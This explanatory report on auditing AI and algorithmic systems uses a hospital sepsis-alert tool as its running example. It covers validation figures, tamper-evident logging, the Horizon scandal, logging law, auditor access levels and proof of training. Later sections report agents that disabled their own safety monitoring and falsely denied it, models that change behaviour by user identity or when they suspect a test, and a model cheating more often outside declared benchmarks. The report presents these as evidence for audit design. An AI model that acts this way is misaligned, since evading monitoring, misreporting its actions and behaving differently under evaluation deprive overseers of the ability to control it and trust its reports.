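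In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case of sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

The researchers also measured the area under the curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

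Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Much of the gap between Epic's results and the study's came from their criteria. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong given its definition. But a nurse gains little from an alarm that goes off after a doctor has ordered antibiotics, so the Michigan criteria seem much better suited to deciding whether to use the model.

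### What has changed since then

These figures are out of date for hospitals that have updated. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses a different type of model and which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran in the background on the same patients.

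Most alerts are still false. When the researchers set the threshold at each health system so that the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 out of 100 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another's settings.

The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, because the new version is unreliable during that hour if no blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce the share of cases caught there from 60% to about 42%.

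By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of its sepsis model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. An auditor therefore has to ask which version a hospital uses.

More hospitals now check their own models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed an American Hospital Association survey partly funded by the US government. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of these, 71% said that they had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier. Only 58% said that they monitored all or most of them after introducing them. These figures are self-reported, and about half of the hospitals invited did not respond. Some hospitals do more than the survey covers. Dutta and colleagues, for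 example, ran the new sepsis model for more than five months without showing clinicians the scores before their hospitals considered using it.

Hospitals may soon have less information about the predictive tools they use. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) explains that since January 2025, certified US health-record software has had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool it offers, including how the developer validated it. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a new federal rule eliminates the requirement for these model cards. The changes take effect around the end of 2026, according to the text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026). Developers can still publish the information voluntarily, but a hospital that wants it may have to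 demand it in the contract.

Private certification is also growing. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) describes a new AI certification from the Joint Commission, a US health-care standards group. Hackensack Meridian Health became the first health system to earn it in August 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*). The certification is closer to a governance audit than to a model audit, so patients should not take it as evidence that a particular alarm works.

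### What an audit opinion can properly say

An audit can support only a narrow opinion, not a general claim such as "the sepsis software is safe". An auditor might state that from March to May 2026, version 4.2 with a threshold of 0.30 paged a nurse for 270 of the 300 adult ward patients who developed sepsis, under a definition given in the report. This opinion does not cover children or the emergency department. Showing that the pages saved lives would require a different study. Wong and colleagues likewise note that they did not measure the new model's effect on deaths.

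The auditor should also state in the opinion how confident they are. Catching 270 of 300 cases is exactly the nine in ten that the contract requires. But with only 300 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 93%, so the software's long-run rate could well be below the requirement. The auditor can report that the software met the target in those three months, but not that it will keep doing so. If two weeks of logs are missing, the auditor should mention this in the opinion, and if most of the logs are missing, the auditor should decline to give an opinion.

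Finally, the opinion should list the conditions under which it lapses. For the sepsis software, these could include a new model version, a different threshold, a new laboratory analyser or the first use on children. These conditions work only if the hospital records such changes and tells the auditor. An expiry date, perhaps a year later, would guard against changes that nobody notices, such as a gradual shift in the kind of patients the hospital admits.

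## Records that let a decision be reconstructed

An auditor can reconstruct a decision only from records made at the time. Verma and colleagues list poor logging among the organisational obstacles to auditing AI. The table shows what the hospital would need to have stored about one decision its sepsis software made on the night the patient died.

| Field | Example | What nobody could establish without it |
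| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Pulse 118, blood pressure 92/60, no lactate result | Whether a laboratory feed had dropped out |
| Model and prompt version | Model 4.2, no prompt | Whether an update had changed the score |
| Settings | Threshold 0.40 | Whether the software should have sent a page |
| Tools called | Laboratory database, no reply | Whether the software tried to fetch the missing result |
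| Output | Score 0.31, no page | What the software sent to the ward |
| What staff saw | A green "low risk" label | Whether the screen misled the nurse |
| What staff did | A nurse opened the patient's file at 02:40 | Whether anyone checked on the patient |
| Time | 02:14:07 | Which event came first |

Unlike the sepsis model, a chatbot has a prompt, the text that instructs its language model. A chatbot's log would need to include the prompt, because a developer can change the chatbot's behaviour by rewriting one sentence of it.

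Suppose the log contains everything in the table except the threshold. The settings file now contains 0.40 but keeps no history, and staff disagree about whether a colleague raised it from 0.30 before or after the death. If the threshold was 0.30 that night, a score of 0.31 should have triggered a page, so the software failed and the supplier has to explain why. If it was 0.40, the software worked as configured, and the hospital has to explain who raised the threshold. The log is consistent with either threshold, so an investigator can't tell which organisation is at fault.

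Even a complete log can mislead if its timestamps come from clocks that disagree. If the pager server's clock runs four minutes slow, a nurse who called a doctor just before a page arrived will seem to have been responding to it.

### Replaying a decision and explaining it

An investigator can replay a decision by running the stored model on the stored input and settings. If the new score matches the logged one, that confirms the log is consistent with the model, but an explanation also has to identify what in the input or the model led to the decision. Replay can help here too. For example, the investigator can add a plausible lactate result to the input and see whether the score rises above the threshold.

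The sepsis model gives the same score for the same input, so replaying it is easy, but language models usually pick each word partly at random. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which someone asks a model the same clinical question ten times. Seven answers share one meaning, two share another, and one has a third. Suppose the rarest answer harmed a patient, and the model gives it 10% of the time. The chance that ten replays all miss it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Failing to reproduce an answer in ten replays is therefore weak evidence that the model never gave it, so the hospital needs to store the answer itself.

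Storing the random numbers the model used would help, but may not be enough to reconstruct a decision. A provider's computers often process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect how the computers round numbers. This occasionally changes a word in the model's output, and then everything after it.

Updates are a bigger problem. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers change a model's weights, safety filters and built-in prompts after release, while deployers change the documents it searches. A hospital that uses the model over the internet has no copy of it and may not know that it has changed. The hospital's contract could require the provider to announce each new version and keep the old ones. Without such a clause, an auditor who reruns a decision six months later may be testing a different system under the same name.

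### How a tamper-evident log works

Anyone who can edit a log can also edit the evidence against them. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, but it makes later changes detectable. It relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find other data with the same hash. If H is the hash function, the hash of entry n is

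hash(n) = H(entry n, hash(n − 1))

With hashes shortened to four characters, the hospital's log might grow like this:

1. The recorder writes "3 March, 09:14, threshold raised from 0.30 to 0.40, account ward7" and calculates the hash 7c1e.
2. It writes the next entry, "3 March, 09:15, score 0.22, no page", adds 7c1e to it, and calculates the hash of both together, b902.
3. It adds b902 to the third entry, and continues in the same way.
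4. Every hour, the hospital sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator or a commercial timestamping service, which stores it with the date.

Suppose a manager later deletes the threshold change. The second entry still contains 7c1e, which no longer matches anything, so a checker would notice. The manager could recalculate every later hash in seconds by computer, and the log would look consistent again. Only the outsider's copy of the final hash, which would no longer match the log, would then reveal the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that if the operator runs the log within its own sphere of trust, everyone still has to trust the operator.

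*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes such a log for AI agents. The log groups entries into batches and combines their hashes in pairs, repeating this with the results until one hash remains for each batch. To prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 100, its owner has to show only about seven other hashes, not the other 99 entries. In tests on simulated agent activity, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. It also detected every attempt to show different people different versions of the log.

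Bindschaedler and colleagues store the hashes on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single organisation controls, but they acknowledge that this is often unnecessary. An internal audit needs only storage that nobody can overwrite, and two organisations that already trust the same auditor or timestamping service can use that service instead. A blockchain helps mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral outsider. The hospital and its regulator would probably not need one.

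A matching hash proves that nobody has altered an entry since the hospital lodged the hash. It does not prove that the entry was true when the recorder wrote it, because a faulty sensor's reading also gets a valid hash. It also does not prove that the log is complete, which Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude from their aims. An event that the software never reports to the recorder leaves no gap in the chain. An intruder can also rewrite whatever the recorder has added since the last lodged hash, so lodging one every minute gives better protection than every hour.

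A log's completeness is easier to check against another organization's records. If the pager company's server delivered 412 pages in March and the hospital's log contains 409, three entries are missing. The recorder can also write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, so that gaps show when it was off.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows how much harm false records can do when courts trust them. In 1999, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon's figures showed that a branch should have held more cash than it did, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch.

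Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft, fraud and false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office brought roughly 700 of these prosecutions. Some subpostmasters went to prison, and many lost their savings. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. In one case, the screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. Pressing "Enter" again made Horizon record the delivery four times, so the branch seemed to be £24,000 short. A tamper-evident log would have preserved all four entries.

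The law made such errors hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament then removed this requirement, and courts instead presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. In a 2007 civil case, a judge ordered the subpostmaster Lee Castleton to repay about £26,000, and Castleton also became liable for about £321,000 in legal costs. He had called the Post Office's helpline dozens of times about the unexplained shortfalls. But to prove that the software was at fault, he would have needed its error records, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held.

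The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, citing the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose problems with its Horizon accounting system. Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers operate correctly.

The presumption makes trials faster and cheaper, because prosecutors don't need an expert to vouch for every phone bill and till receipt. But it puts the burden of proof on the person with the least access to the evidence. It seems fairer to require an organisation that relies on a disputed record to disclose the system's known bugs and say who could alter the data. The same rule would suit the sepsis software, because the dead patient's family could not find a bug in it on their own.

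### Reviewability

Horizon's transaction data alone could not have settled these cases. The courts also needed to know what callers had told the helpline, which bugs Fujitsu had found and who had changed accounts remotely. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses the term "reviewability" for record-keeping that covers the people and procedures around a model as well as the model.

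Cobbe and colleagues derive the idea from English administrative law, which lets courts review decisions by public bodies. The judge mostly examines whether the official reached the decision properly, for example by considering all the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones, rather than whether the decision was right. A court can often do this without an explanation of the official's reasoning, since administrative law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can likewise learn a lot about an automated decision without understanding the model, by checking who chose the model's inputs, what data it learned from and how staff used its output.

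Their framework divides the life of a system into four stages:

| Stage | What to record, for the sepsis software |
| --- | --- |
| Commissioning | Why the hospital wanted the software, which risks it assessed, what the contract promised |
| Model building | Where the training data came from, which options the developers rejected, how they tested the model |
| Decision-making | Who received training, what the software and the staff did each night, what happened to the patients |
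| Investigation | What each audit found, what the hospital changed afterwards, who received copies of the records |

Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the manual. A manual might require a nurse to confirm every low score, while the log shows 60 confirmations in one minute at the end of each shift. They also warn that an incomplete record can lead investigators to blame the wrong people. If the hospital logs every step its nurses take but not how managers chose the threshold, an investigation will probably fault the nurses.

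They recommend keeping records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will judge them, rather than recording everything, which could bury an investigator in irrelevant files. This is sensible but leaves a lot to the organisation's discretion. The organisation has to guess years ahead who will ask questions and about what, and may prefer not to record its own doubts.

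### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12*, the European Commission's online text of the provision, requires the logs to cover events that help to identify risks, detect major changes to the system and monitor how it works in use. For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so a provider could argue that a log without the threshold complies.

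The EU AI Act has more specific logging requirements for remote biometric identification, such as police cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a database. Logs of these systems must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. A man whom the police wrongly stopped could therefore find out which image the system had matched to him. But the Act doesn't require the logs to include images that produced no match, so an auditor might be unable to tell how often the system missed someone it should have found.

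Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, sets out these duties in a non-binding guide to record-keeping, which also suggests fields such as a unique identifier for each record and the identity of whoever logged the event. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. An investigator in year three might therefore have a full description of how the sepsis software was meant to work but no record of what it did that night. Castleton's case shows the risk, because the High Court's findings about Horizon came twelve years after he lost. A hospital could reasonably argue that if a system's errors may lead to lawsuits, its logs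 should be kept for several years.

Rules for automated vehicles specify more precisely what must be recorded. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant attention from the driver, requires a recorder that logs the date and time whenever the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or fails seriously. This is often enough to establish whether the driver or the system was in control just before a crash, and data recovered from a car can become central evidence in court. But these entries contain no camera images, so they can't show why the system failed to brake for a cyclist.

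### AI agents and several organisations' logs

The sepsis software makes one decision at a time, while an AI agent may take thousands of actions in a row. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn that an agent may have permission for every step and still produce a result that nobody approved. An investigator therefore needs the whole sequence of actions. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) propose a record that runs from the source data through each decision and action to its effects, with an entry whenever one agent hands work to another.

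For each action, the recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built stores what the agent proposed and, separately, what ran. It also stores which automatic checks the action passed, who approved it, what that person saw and what changed as a result. The record includes which documents the agent had read, which code version was running and which other agent had asked for the action. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because the reasoning varies between models and providers may forbid logging it.

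Putting these in separate fields makes a log much easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the decisions of automatic checks, only about 1 in 77 results from an ordinary text search was relevant, whereas every result was relevant when the log had separate fields.

Organisations that work together need records that can be checked against each other. Suppose a hospital's agent orders 10 mg tablets from a pharmacy's agent, and 100 mg tablets arrive. The hospital's log shows an order for 10 mg, and the pharmacy's shows one for 100 mg. Both logs may be intact even though they contradict each other. Under Bindschaedler and colleagues' proposal, the pharmacy's entry would include the hash of the hospital's original request and a signed statement of what the hospital's agent had authority to order. An investigator could then see that the order in the pharmacy's log doesn't match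 the hospital's request.

An agent that can edit files and change settings may also be able to interfere with its own log, and it could do so without any plan to deceive. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks, and that one of them then falsely denied it. An agent's own account is therefore a poor substitute for an independent record.

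The recorder should run on a separate system, under an account that the agent cannot use. One way to do this is to route every action through a gateway that records it before forwarding the request, although the agent might find a way around the gateway. The engineers who run the agent shouldn't be able to switch off the recorder on their own, because an agent working with their permissions could then do the same.

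### Privacy and storage costs

Storage is cheap for systems that handle numbers and short texts. If the sepsis software scores 500 patients every 15 minutes, it makes 48,000 decisions a day. At 2,000 bytes each, a year's records take up about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Making the records tamper-evident adds little to the cost. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured an extra 512 bytes per entry, and depositing the hashes for 100,000 entries cost them $2.30. Video and copies of every web page that an agent reads are far more expensive to keep.

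Privacy is the harder problem, because a log detailed enough to reconstruct a patient's last night contains that patient's medical data and a minute-by-minute account of what the nurses did. Managers could use it to monitor staff, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that police and surveillance agencies may also be interested in such records.

Encryption reduces the risk. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry's contents with a different key, so a hospital can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest secret. The other entries stay secret only while the hospital controls the keys, because a court that orders it to hand over the key for a whole batch can read everything in that batch.

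Since the chain holds only hashes of the contents, the hospital can also delete a patient's data without breaking the chain. But someone could still work out a short entry, such as a blood pressure reading, from its hash by hashing every possible value until one matches. The hospital can prevent this by adding random characters to each entry before hashing it, as long as it deletes those characters along with the data.

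The hospital could also delete detailed records after a year or two unless there has been a death, a complaint or an unexplained gap in the log. This would protect most patients' privacy and preserve the evidence in most disputes. It works less well for errors that nobody notices at the time, such as a missed case of sepsis where doctors blamed the symptoms on the patient's heart.

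## What auditors must be able to see

Even a complete log helps auditors only if they are allowed to read it. Some auditors can only type questions into a chatbot, while others can read its training data and interview its engineers, so two audits of the same model can justify very different conclusions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that properly interpreting an audit's results requires knowing what access the auditors had.

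### Kinds of access

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and look at its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities from which a language model picks its next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and lets the auditor train the model further. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers what surrounds the model, such as source code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results. Interviews with staff are also a form of outside-the-box access.

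| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only (black-box) | "The chatbot gave dangerous advice in 12 of 1,000 test conversations" | "The chatbot never gives dangerous advice" |
| Some internal data (grey-box) | "The model rated the wrong dose almost as probable as the right one" | "This part of the model caused the error" |
| The whole model (white-box) | "A little extra training brings back knowledge that the developer tried to remove" | "The developer knew this before release" |
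| Documents, data and staff (outside-the-box) | "The developer's own tests found the fault in March" | "The current version still has the fault" |

Auditors with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. They also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters to a company that plans to use the model without the filter.

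White-box access makes it easier to find inputs that cause failures. A computer can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and keep adjusting the input until the model fails. For language models, the result can be a string of gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to try.

Auditors can also examine what a model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' political views. An auditor who relies on queries can show only that the chatbot didn't seem to pander in the conversations tested. The auditor would have stronger evidence against pandering if they couldn't tell from the model's internal numbers whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, although a better search might still find that information.

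*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, the ability to query a system and see its outputs, because outputs are concrete evidence about the system itself. Its claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice is too optimistic, because auditors usually query a model through an API, a connection for software, while most consumers use an app that may add its own instructions and filters. For a mental health evaluation it published in August 2026, Transluce, a US research nonprofit, received privileged access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how their APIs and apps differ.

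But the paper is right that auditors must, at minimum, be able to run the system, because even a complete set of documents would only let them judge a description of it.

### Testing a claim about patient records

Suppose the hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters, and the supplier says it did not train the model on the hospital's patient records.

An auditor with black-box access can enter the first half of a real record and see whether the model completes it. If the model adds the right diagnosis and a date that nobody could have guessed, the supplier's statement is almost certainly false. If it doesn't, the auditor learns little, because a model can learn from a record without being able to reproduce it.

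With grey-box access, the auditor can take 1,000 records written before the model was trained and 1,000 similar ones written afterwards, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to their wording. If it consistently assigns higher probabilities to the older records, it may have learned from them. But a change in how doctors write records could produce the same pattern.

White-box access allows sharper tests, such as training the model further on a few of the records and checking whether it then recites others. But a model's weights contain no list of the documents it was trained on, so finding nothing still doesn't prove the supplier's statement. In Casper and colleagues' summary of audit methods, only outside-the-box access lets an auditor evaluate the training data.

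With that access, the auditor can search the data for records of the hospital's patients. Finding none supports the supplier's statement if the supplier has handed over everything. A dishonest supplier could show the auditor one folder and withhold another, so the auditor also needs evidence that the model was trained only on the data in the folder provided.

### Documents and the people behind them

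The mathematician Maurice Chiodo objects that documents are useless to an auditor who cannot talk to people. A supplier might state in its files, for instance, that it removed all personal data before training. Perhaps only the engineer who did the work could explain that the program searched for names but not hospital numbers.

Auditors don't seem to need every record explained to them. An auditor who finds a patient's record in the training data, for example, can understand it without help. Explanations seem much more necessary for documents that describe what people intended or decided, because these often leave out the doubts, shortcuts and misunderstandings. Auditors can interview the people involved, but people forget things and few will contradict their employer in front of a manager. It helps to interview the engineers alone and to check their answers against the files.

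### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What auditors take on trust | What they examine | What they can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company tells them | One system, mainly through queries, plus some documents and interviews, usually over a few weeks | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
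| AAL-2, moderate | That their samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Key systems with some internal data, decision records, past incidents and staff from several departments, over months | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | That their monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | All models and training data, any process or decision, over several years | Collusion between several parties, tampered chips |
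| AAL-4, very high | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Everything above, plus the hardware, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Completely new methods of deception |

An AAL-1 auditor checking the supplier's statement about patient records would receive a written assurance about the training. An AAL-2 auditor could read part of the training data, and an AAL-3 auditor could read all of it. An AAL-3 auditor would also check how the company had used its computing power. Training a large model takes a lot of it, so if the records don't explain why thousands of chips were busy for a month, the company may have trained a model it hasn't disclosed.

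In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, but thought that with large investments AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They estimated, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of such models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

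That goal is modest, because an AAL-2 audit might not catch a company that set out to deceive its auditors. The scale also combines access, time and independence into one number, which is easy to quote but can hide a weakness in one of them. An audit that gave access to the full weights of every model but no contact with staff wouldn't fit any of the four levels. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if companies adopted its advice.

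### Secrecy and secure access

Companies have serious reasons to refuse deep access. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model and remove its safeguards. Training data and users' conversations may contain personal information that privacy law protects. Export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see technical details. An auditor who works for several developers could carry secrets from one to another.

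A company with something to hide can also use these reasons to limit access. Casper and colleagues note that developers have strong incentives to do so unless the law requires access. They cite Google's 2021 claim to the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and they call the claim unsubstantiated.

Auditors can work in a secure room at the company, so that the model's weights never leave the building. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. But on-site work is expensive, and a company that supplies the room and the computers may be able to watch the tests.

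A company can also restrict who sees what. In mergers, a "clean team" may read another firm's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where it could misuse them. An AI audit could similarly divide its work so that no single auditor sees all the secrets. This would make leaks less damaging, but auditors would find it harder to notice faults that appear only when the parts are combined.

Auditors can do some white-box work remotely. They send a program to the company, which runs it on the model and returns only the results. They can develop the program on a mock version of the model. The results can still leak secrets, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal numbers. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

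A secure enclave lets an auditor test a company's model while keeping the model private from the auditor and the tests private from the company. It is a sealed-off part of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner and can prove which program it is running. The company loads its model, the auditor loads the tests, and only the agreed results come out. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

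Contracts can add penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because developers regularly recruit researchers from one another. This argument addresses worries about trade secrets well, but it is weaker on theft, since every additional person or device with access gives a thief another target. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors already can.

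### A proof of training, step by step

Brundage and colleagues list "proof of training" among the records for AAL-3. Such a proof links a particular set of data to a particular model, which is the link missing from the search for patient records. One version uses hashes, the short strings that reveal any later change to a file:

1. Before training, the supplier divides its data into 1,000 batches and gives the auditor a hash of each.
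2. After training on each batch, the supplier saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and sends the auditor its hash.
3. When the training is over, the auditor picks some of the batches at random.
4. In a secure room, the supplier produces these batches and the checkpoints from before and after each one. The auditor compares them with the hashes and searches the batches for patient records.
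5. The auditor repeats the training on each chosen batch, starting from the earlier checkpoint, and checks that the result matches the later one.
6. The auditor compares the hash of the last checkpoint with that of the model the hospital uses.

If the supplier had secretly added patient records to a batch, repeating the training would produce different weights. The supplier can't prepare for the check, because it has to send the hashes before it knows which batches the auditor will choose.

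To catch a smaller deception, the auditor has to repeat more of the training. Suppose the supplier cheated on 10 of the 1,000 batches. If the auditor checks 100, the chance of missing all 10 is about 0.9^10, or 35%. To reduce this to 5%, the auditor has to check about 260 batches, which means repeating 26% of the training. For the sepsis model, that might take an afternoon. For a language model that cost $100 million to train, it would cost about $26 million, far more than Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a year at AAL-3. The supplier also has to store 1,000 copies of the model.

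The proof has gaps. Computers may round numbers slightly differently each time, so the auditor has to accept small mismatches, and a supplier might hide a little extra training within that margin. The auditor also has to confirm that the training started from random weights, since the model could otherwise have already learned from patient records. A search may also overlook a record that someone has reworded.

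A zero-knowledge proof would let the supplier prove that it had trained the model correctly without showing the auditor any data. But producing one takes far more computing power than the training, so the method is not practical for large models.

### Systems that their makers tune to pass

Deep access doesn't help much if the system behaves differently during the audit. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution during the test.

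An AI developer can achieve something similar without such software. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know about a test can change how a model responds to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that measures its progress on the same public test every week will tend to keep whatever changes raise the score, including ones that help only on that test.

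Auditors can protect themselves by writing new test cases for each audit and keeping them secret. Brundage and colleagues also want test environments where the company can't observe the tests. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical patterns characteristic of each model to check that the model they received is the one the company's customers use.

Auditors can also check their results against records from daily use. If the sepsis software catches 95% of cases in the audit but 80% on the wards, the auditor should find out why before giving an opinion. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as sicker patients in the test, but the lower figure is the one that matters to the hospital.

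### Models that adapt to the examiner

A model can also treat an auditor differently even if no one intended it to. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Transluce, August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's Claude models behave differently depending on who the user is. They used Claude Code, a programming tool that can show the model the user's email address, and added a note with the user's name and job.

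The researchers gave the models 280 identities, 70 each of well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. For every identity, the tasks had nothing to do with the user. The models predicted their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline requests, such as asking how to create a convincing hoax.

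The average effects were small. With well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effects were larger with some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence fell by 5 percentage points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious.

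Selecting the most extreme of 280 people tends to exaggerate an effect, because extreme results are partly due to chance. Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, most of which had not been used in that selection. Confidence was lower with Askell in 22 of the models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these shifts. But a famous safety researcher who audits a model under their own name may not see the behavior a nurse would see, so auditors should also test from ordinary accounts. Reading the models' written reasoning would rarely have exposed the shifts, because the user's identity appeared there in only 0.84% of the main experiment's trials.

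Many models also suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests that the institute runs before companies release their models. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

An alignment evaluation checks whether a model reliably pursues its intended goals. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the institute's evaluations, in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and testers look for sabotage of safety research. The testers found no confirmed sabotage in four earlier models, but they did find that models could tell tests from real use.

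The 96% figure measures how often the model suspected a test, not whether suspicion changed its behaviour. A model that suspected a test just as often in real use, and behaved the same way there, would be no problem for auditors. But if suspicion does affect behaviour, most of the test runs provide little evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves without that suspicion, and the bound rises to about 7%.

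There is some evidence that a model's suspicion of being tested can affect its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a close relative of Mythos 5.2, cheated on a task by taking a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

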